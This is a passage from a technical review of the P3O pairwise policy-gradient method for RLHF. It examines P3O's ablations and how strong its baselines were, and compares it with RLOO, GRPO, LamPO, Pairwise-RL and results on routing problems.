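In one printed example, the prompt asks how to make soap at home. The P3O policy's answer included freezing the ingredients and using deodorants. Online DPO's answer was that soap cannot be made at home, PPO's was about helping the local community, and the SFT model's was close to gibberish. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answer in all three pairings and praised its detail. That is a fair judgment of the four responses, but it is little evidence that anyone could make soap by following P3O's. Winning 69.3% of comparisons against an SFT model this weak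 is not a demanding test.

### Clipping, the KL penalty and the missing experiment

Wu and colleagues ran two ablations on HH, each changing one part of the algorithm. In the first, they trained P3O-V2 with and without clipping at learning rates of 1, 5 and 10 × 10⁻⁶. Clipping improved the frontier, mostly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped more at the higher learning rates, which makes sense because small steps keep the importance ratios close to 1 and leave little to clip.

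In the second, they set β to 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values improved the frontier slightly but lowered the final reward by more, so they recommend a small β. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect in the proxy score when they added a KL penalty to PPO, but the improvement did not carry over to the gold score.

Neither ablation tests the use of reward differences, the idea that sets P3O apart from PPO. P3O uses reward differences, has no critic, treats the whole response as one action and clips differently from PPO, and any of these could account for its better results. To isolate the reward difference, one could keep P3O's whole-response update and replace the second response's reward with a learned baseline.

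A simpler and more direct test of the invariance claim would be to add a different random offset to the rewards of each prompt and train PPO and P3O again. P3O's results should not change, and any drop in PPO's would measure how much harm offsets do in practice. Wu and colleagues did not run this experiment, so while their theorem shows that an offset can change PPO's update, it remains unclear whether offsets caused PPO's weaker results.

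### How strong the baselines were

Later work shows that PPO's results can depend heavily on settings other than the learning rate. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a basic PPO with a batch size of 64, then normalised the advantages, used larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. On introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, basic PPO solved 18.0% within five attempts, below the 38.6% of the SFT model it started from. PPO with all three changes solved 44.4%.

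On HH the same techniques made almost no difference. On a reward model not used in training, the SFT model scored 0.532, basic PPO scored 0.706, and PPO with all the techniques scored 0.718. So lacking these techniques does not necessarily make a PPO baseline on HH weak.

Xu and colleagues' ranking of PPO and DPO is harder to reconcile with the P3O paper's. They also tested an iterated form of DPO that works much like online DPO. It scored 0.678 on HH, below even the basic PPO. GPT-4 preferred the full PPO in 36% of comparisons and iterated DPO in 28%, with 36% ties. In the P3O paper, online DPO's reward was 0.315 higher than PPO's. The two studies used different base models and implementations, and Wu and colleagues scored their policies with the same reward model used to train them, which online DPO may have exploited. Still, the reversed ranking could mean that Wu and colleagues' PPO runs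 fell short of what PPO can do on HH.

Wu and colleagues tested DPO only in its online form, so they did not directly show that P3O outperforms the original, offline version. But offline DPO scored just 0.611 in the HH experiments of Xu and colleagues, so online DPO was probably the stronger baseline.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and with offline DPO on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. When trained on HH, the two were nearly level, at 57.9 and 57.8. The choice of data mattered more, with PPO scoring 62.2 when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. They also found that tuning β was important for PPO, and β is among the PPO settings for which the P3O paper reports no search.

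Two of P3O's authors, Zhu and Wu, were on a team that reported that a well-tuned PPO was competitive. The team built Starling-7B, an open language model that, according to Wu's home page, came out in November 2023, two months after the P3O paper. In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, the team described PPO's hyperparameters as challenging to optimise but reported that with the best settings "the online RL methods yielded comparably strong results". The team settled on another algorithm, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment.

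More recent work has not produced an agreed ranking. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the field as fragmented, with "limited clarity on the effectiveness of different methods". They propose a common mathematical framework for DPO and several other methods, including REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient) with a leave-one-out baseline, which P3O resembles.

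## Later methods built on reward differences, and tests of P3O by others

Much of the later evidence on P3O's central idea comes from experiments with other algorithms. On fresh samples, P3O has the same gradient as an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

### RLOO as an average over pairs

RLOO samples K responses to a prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If R_i is the penalised reward of response y_i, the gradient estimate is

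(1/K) Σ_i (R_i − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j) ∇log π(y_i).

With two responses this becomes (R₁ − R₂)(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂))/2, which is exactly the pairwise policy gradient. With more responses, the bracket is the average of the gaps R_i − R_j. Grouping the terms by pair turns the whole expression into the average of

(R_i − R_j)(∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)) / 2

over all pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so RLOO with K = 4 averages six P3O gradients.

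Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether their method could handle more than two responses. RLOO already did this for the unclipped gradient. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) credit the RLOO estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling in *Back to Basics*, which does not cite P3O.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on TL;DR and HH, the two datasets from the P3O paper. They used Pythia-6.9B on both and Llama-7B on HH only. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the dataset's original responses, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

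| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO (offline) | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Two-response RLOO beat PPO in all three settings, which is independent support for P3O's gradient on the tasks P3O was designed for. The size of the lead is less reliable, because the PPO run on HH with Llama may have gone wrong. Its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 58.6 for two-response RLOO. Using four responses instead of two helped in two settings and hurt in the third, and the average win rate rose only from 61.3% to 61.9%.

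The table also comes close to an experiment missing from the P3O paper, one that changes only the baseline. REINFORCE and RLOO both treat the whole response as one action, and neither has a critic. REINFORCE here subtracts a running average of all rewards so far, which can remove only an offset that every prompt shares. Two-response RLOO subtracts the reward of another response to the same prompt, and it scored 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points higher than REINFORCE. We can't tell how much of that gain came from removing arbitrary offsets, because RLOO's subtraction removes every difference in average reward between prompts, including differences in difficulty, and because RLOO also had two responses per prompt to learn from.

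P3O adds importance ratios and clipping to this gradient, but these may matter little when training takes few steps on each batch. Ahmadian and colleagues took two steps per batch in their PPO runs. The loss hit the clipping limit less than 5% of the time, and removing the clipping and then the ratio gave, if anything, slightly higher rewards. This fits the ablation in the P3O paper, where clipping helped more at higher learning rates. The finding may not carry over to P3O, however, because its ratios cover whole responses and drift much further from 1 than PPO's single-token ratios.

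Ahmadian and colleagues also worked with Hugging Face to add RLOO to TRL, an open-source training library, so P3O's unclipped gradient has been available there under another name.

### GRPO and the size of the gap

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also compares several responses to one prompt. Its advantage for response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

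where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards of the group. An offset raises r_i and the mean equally and leaves the standard deviation alone, so GRPO is invariant to offsets too.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage but computes and clips importance ratios separately for each token, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes. Small changes therefore don't compound as they do in P3O's whole-response ratios, but the correction for reused samples is not exact.

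The bigger difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Two responses with rewards 1.2 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so GRPO assigns them +1 and −1. It would do the same for any two unequal rewards, whether the gap was 0.01 or 10. P3O keeps the gap of 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.01 means that either response is about equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 10 means that the higher-scoring one is almost certain to be preferred. Two-response GRPO therefore discards information that the labellers provided. As in online DPO, this limits the damage from an absurdly high score, but it also gives tiny gaps, which may be noise in the reward model, the same weight as large ones.

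In groups of more than two responses, the treatment of any two depends on the others. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the first two responses differ by 2.0 if the group contains only those two, but by about 0.9 if it contains all four. Gaikwad concludes that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, where a third response never affects the comparison between two others. The paper also labels RLOO group-dependent.

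In RLOO, the difference between two responses' advantages depends much less on the rest of the group. It is always K/(K−1) times their reward gap, where K is the group size. If the fourth response scored −2.2 instead of −0.2, GRPO's difference between the first two would fall to 0.32, while RLOO's would stay at 0.53. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Its advantages are therefore RLOO's multiplied by a constant.

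### Two responses with right-or-wrong rewards

When a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), as in much training on mathematics, two-response GRPO and P3O are nearly the same. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the reward gap is 1 and both methods use advantages of +1 and −1. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the reward contributes nothing to either method's update. On fresh samples, the main differences are that GRPO divides each response's gradient by its length and handles the KL penalty separately.

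Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this two-response form in *It Takes Two*, which does not cite P3O. They trained three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of 2 and 16 responses, and evaluated them on five benchmarks. Training with groups of 2 reached 98.1% of the average performance of training with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

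That percentage includes what the models could do before training. Training with pairs of responses produced about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy that training with groups of sixteen did, and about 85% for the model that started out strongest. The gap was larger on some measures. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, that model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, compared with 56.4% after training with groups of sixteen.

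Wu, Ma and colleagues attribute the success of pairs to the similarity of the two responses. Both come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients tend to be correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the noise. Smaller groups also leave room for more prompts in a batch of the same size. The explanation also applies to P3O's gradient, but the experiments used only right-or-wrong rewards, so they cannot show whether it helps to keep the size of the difference between a reward model's two scores.

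They also show that pairs and large groups weight prompts differently. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a right answer in two-response GRPO gets an average advantage of 1 − p, the same as with an exact average-reward baseline. In a large group it gets (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). For a group with m right and n wrong responses, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives a GRPO gradient of

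(√(mn)/K) × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones).

The same calculation for RLOO gives a factor of mn/(K(K−1)). When one of a prompt's sixteen responses is right, GRPO gives the prompt about half the weight of an evenly split one, while RLOO gives it about a quarter. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts that the policy almost always gets right or wrong. Wu, Ma and colleagues call it an open question whether this helps.

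### Weighted pairs in LamPO

*LamPO* (2026) returns to explicit reward gaps within a group and weights each one. The advantage of response i is the average over the other responses j of

(R_i − R_j) σ((s_i − s_j)/τ),

where s is the log-probability of a response under the policy that sampled it and the temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. At a very high τ every weight approaches one half, which gives RLOO again at half strength.

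At lower temperatures, LamPO gives more weight to changes in responses that were already likely. In the earlier worked example, the better of two responses was 22% as likely as the worse one. At τ = 1, LamPO gives the better response a weight of 0.18 and the worse one 0.82, so the update mostly lowers the probability of the worse response. P3O weights both equally. LamPO is still invariant to offsets, but its weighted update no longer equals the policy gradient in general.

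A closely related paper, *LambdaPO* (2026), argues that comparing each response with the group's mean hides finer differences between responses. But the algebra of RLOO shows that averaging the raw reward gaps over all pairs gives the same update as subtracting the mean, up to a constant factor, so pairwise comparison alone adds no information. Any benefit has to come from how the gaps are weighted or from other changes, such as LambdaPO's extra reward signals.

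### Should each token get its own credit?

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, a paper from ByteDance, criticise P3O and DPO for treating a whole response as one action. They argue that this makes the reward too sparse to show which tokens mattered, and that it uses samples inefficiently. (Their reference for P3O points by mistake to Penalized PPO, one of the unrelated algorithms with the same acronym.)

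Pairwise-RL keeps PPO's critic and token-level advantages but computes the reward by comparing responses. A reward model is given the policy's response and a reference response, in both orders, and the reward is the average probability it assigns to the policy's response being better. Because the model never scores a response on its own, the reward has no arbitrary zero. The critic also receives the reference response, which worked better in five of six categories than leaving it out.

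A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 with PPO. Pairwise-RL did better than PPO on six of eight public benchmarks, with the largest gains on KOR-Bench (54.2 against 50.2) and GPQA (55.1 against 52.1), but worse on BBH and LiveCodeBench. Xu, Zuo and colleagues changed both the reward model and the algorithm and did not run P3O, so their results don't show whether token-level credit improves on P3O.

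They did find that the choice of reference matters. In experiments on a smaller model, using a single random sample from the SFT model as the reference gave an overall score of 39.2, the worst of five samples gave 40.1, and the best of thirty gave 41.7. They attribute the single sample's lower score to its uneven quality, which makes a win mean different things on different prompts. P3O also compares against a single random sample, but it draws a new one each time, so differences in sample quality tend to average out over training.

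Ahmadian and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the objection about token credit. REINFORCE with a running average, which gives the whole response one advantage, did slightly better in all three settings than a policy gradient with a critic and a separate advantage for each token. They also trained PPO with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lowering λ makes PPO rely more on its critic to distribute credit, and the reward fell with each decrease.

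Those responses were short, averaging about 47 tokens for REINFORCE on HH with Llama. Xu, Zuo and colleagues allowed responses of up to about 2,000 tokens, where a single reward applies to far more text. But long solutions do not seem to require token-level credit. Wu, Ma and colleagues gave every token in a response the same advantage, and training with pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 47% to 75%.

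### P3O on routing problems

Wu and colleagues also hoped to see P3O used outside language models. Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026), in *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tried it on two routing problems. In the travelling-salesman problem (TSP), the policy looks for a short tour through a set of points. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), it plans delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. The reward is minus the length of the route, so it requires no reward model and its zero point is not arbitrary. Average route length still varies from one map to another, and a baseline can remove that variation.

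They trained the same network with five algorithms, using two random seeds each. The table shows the average route length (lower is better) after 100 epochs for problems with 50 and 100 locations, with the reported standard deviation across seeds.

| Algorithm | TSP-50 | TSP-100 | CVRP-50 | CVRP-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.81 ± 0.00 | 8.20 ± 0.07 | 10.98 ± 0.04 | 16.78 ± 0.04 |
| P3O-V2 | 5.88 ± 0.01 | 8.41 ± 0.07 | 11.71 ± 0.17 | 18.47 ± 0.52 |
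| POMO | 5.90 ± 0.00 | 8.48 ± 0.01 | 11.23 ± 0.04 | 16.91 ± 0.02 |
| REINFORCE | 5.89 ± 0.00 | 9.79 ± 0.00 | 11.25 ± 0.00 | 17.15 ± 0.01 |
| PPO | 5.90 ± 0.00 | 8.97 ± 0.06 | 11.81 ± 0.12 | 19.54 ± 0.95 |

P3O came second on both TSP sizes and fourth on both CVRP sizes, with a shorter average route than PPO in every column. PPO here also treats the whole route as one action, and its critic predicts the route's length from the map. The main difference between the two methods is therefore that PPO uses a learned baseline and P3O uses a second sample, although their clipping differs too. On TSP-100, PPO reached its best result by epoch 18, while P3O was still improving after epoch 90. On CVRP-100, the gap between them is not large compared with the variation across seeds.

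The rankings overstate P3O's advantage over REINFORCE and POMO. P3O, GRPO and PPO reuse each batch and make about eight times as many gradient updates per epoch. When Sepúlveda and Ruz trained POMO for 800 epochs, which roughly equalises the number of updates, it reached 8.07 on TSP-100 and 16.51 on CVRP-100, much better than P3O's 8.41 and 18.47, though it also saw eight times as many maps. REINFORCE did poorly on TSP-100 because it collapsed right after the first epoch, when its baseline switched to the route that a frozen copy of the policy would choose.

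Sepúlveda and Ruz report 5.7% variation between seeds for P3O on CVRP-100, about twice what the table implies. The 5.7% figure is close to the full difference between the two runs. They suggest that pairwise comparison may be more sensitive to noisy pairs when routes must satisfy constraints. Reward differences alone are an unlikely cause, because POMO also uses them and was among the most stable methods. It subtracts the average reward of four solutions to the same problem, which is RLOO's baseline up to a constant. GRPO also used four solutions per problem, while P3O used two. Running P3O with its gradient averaged over four solutions would show whether the smaller sample caused the variation.

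The study also does not test the published algorithm exactly, because the P3O loss that Sepúlveda and Ruz give in their paper leaves out the importance ratios ρ₁ρ₂. If their code uses this loss, inflated ratios cannot explain the unstable CVRP results, and the original P3O might have done better or worse.
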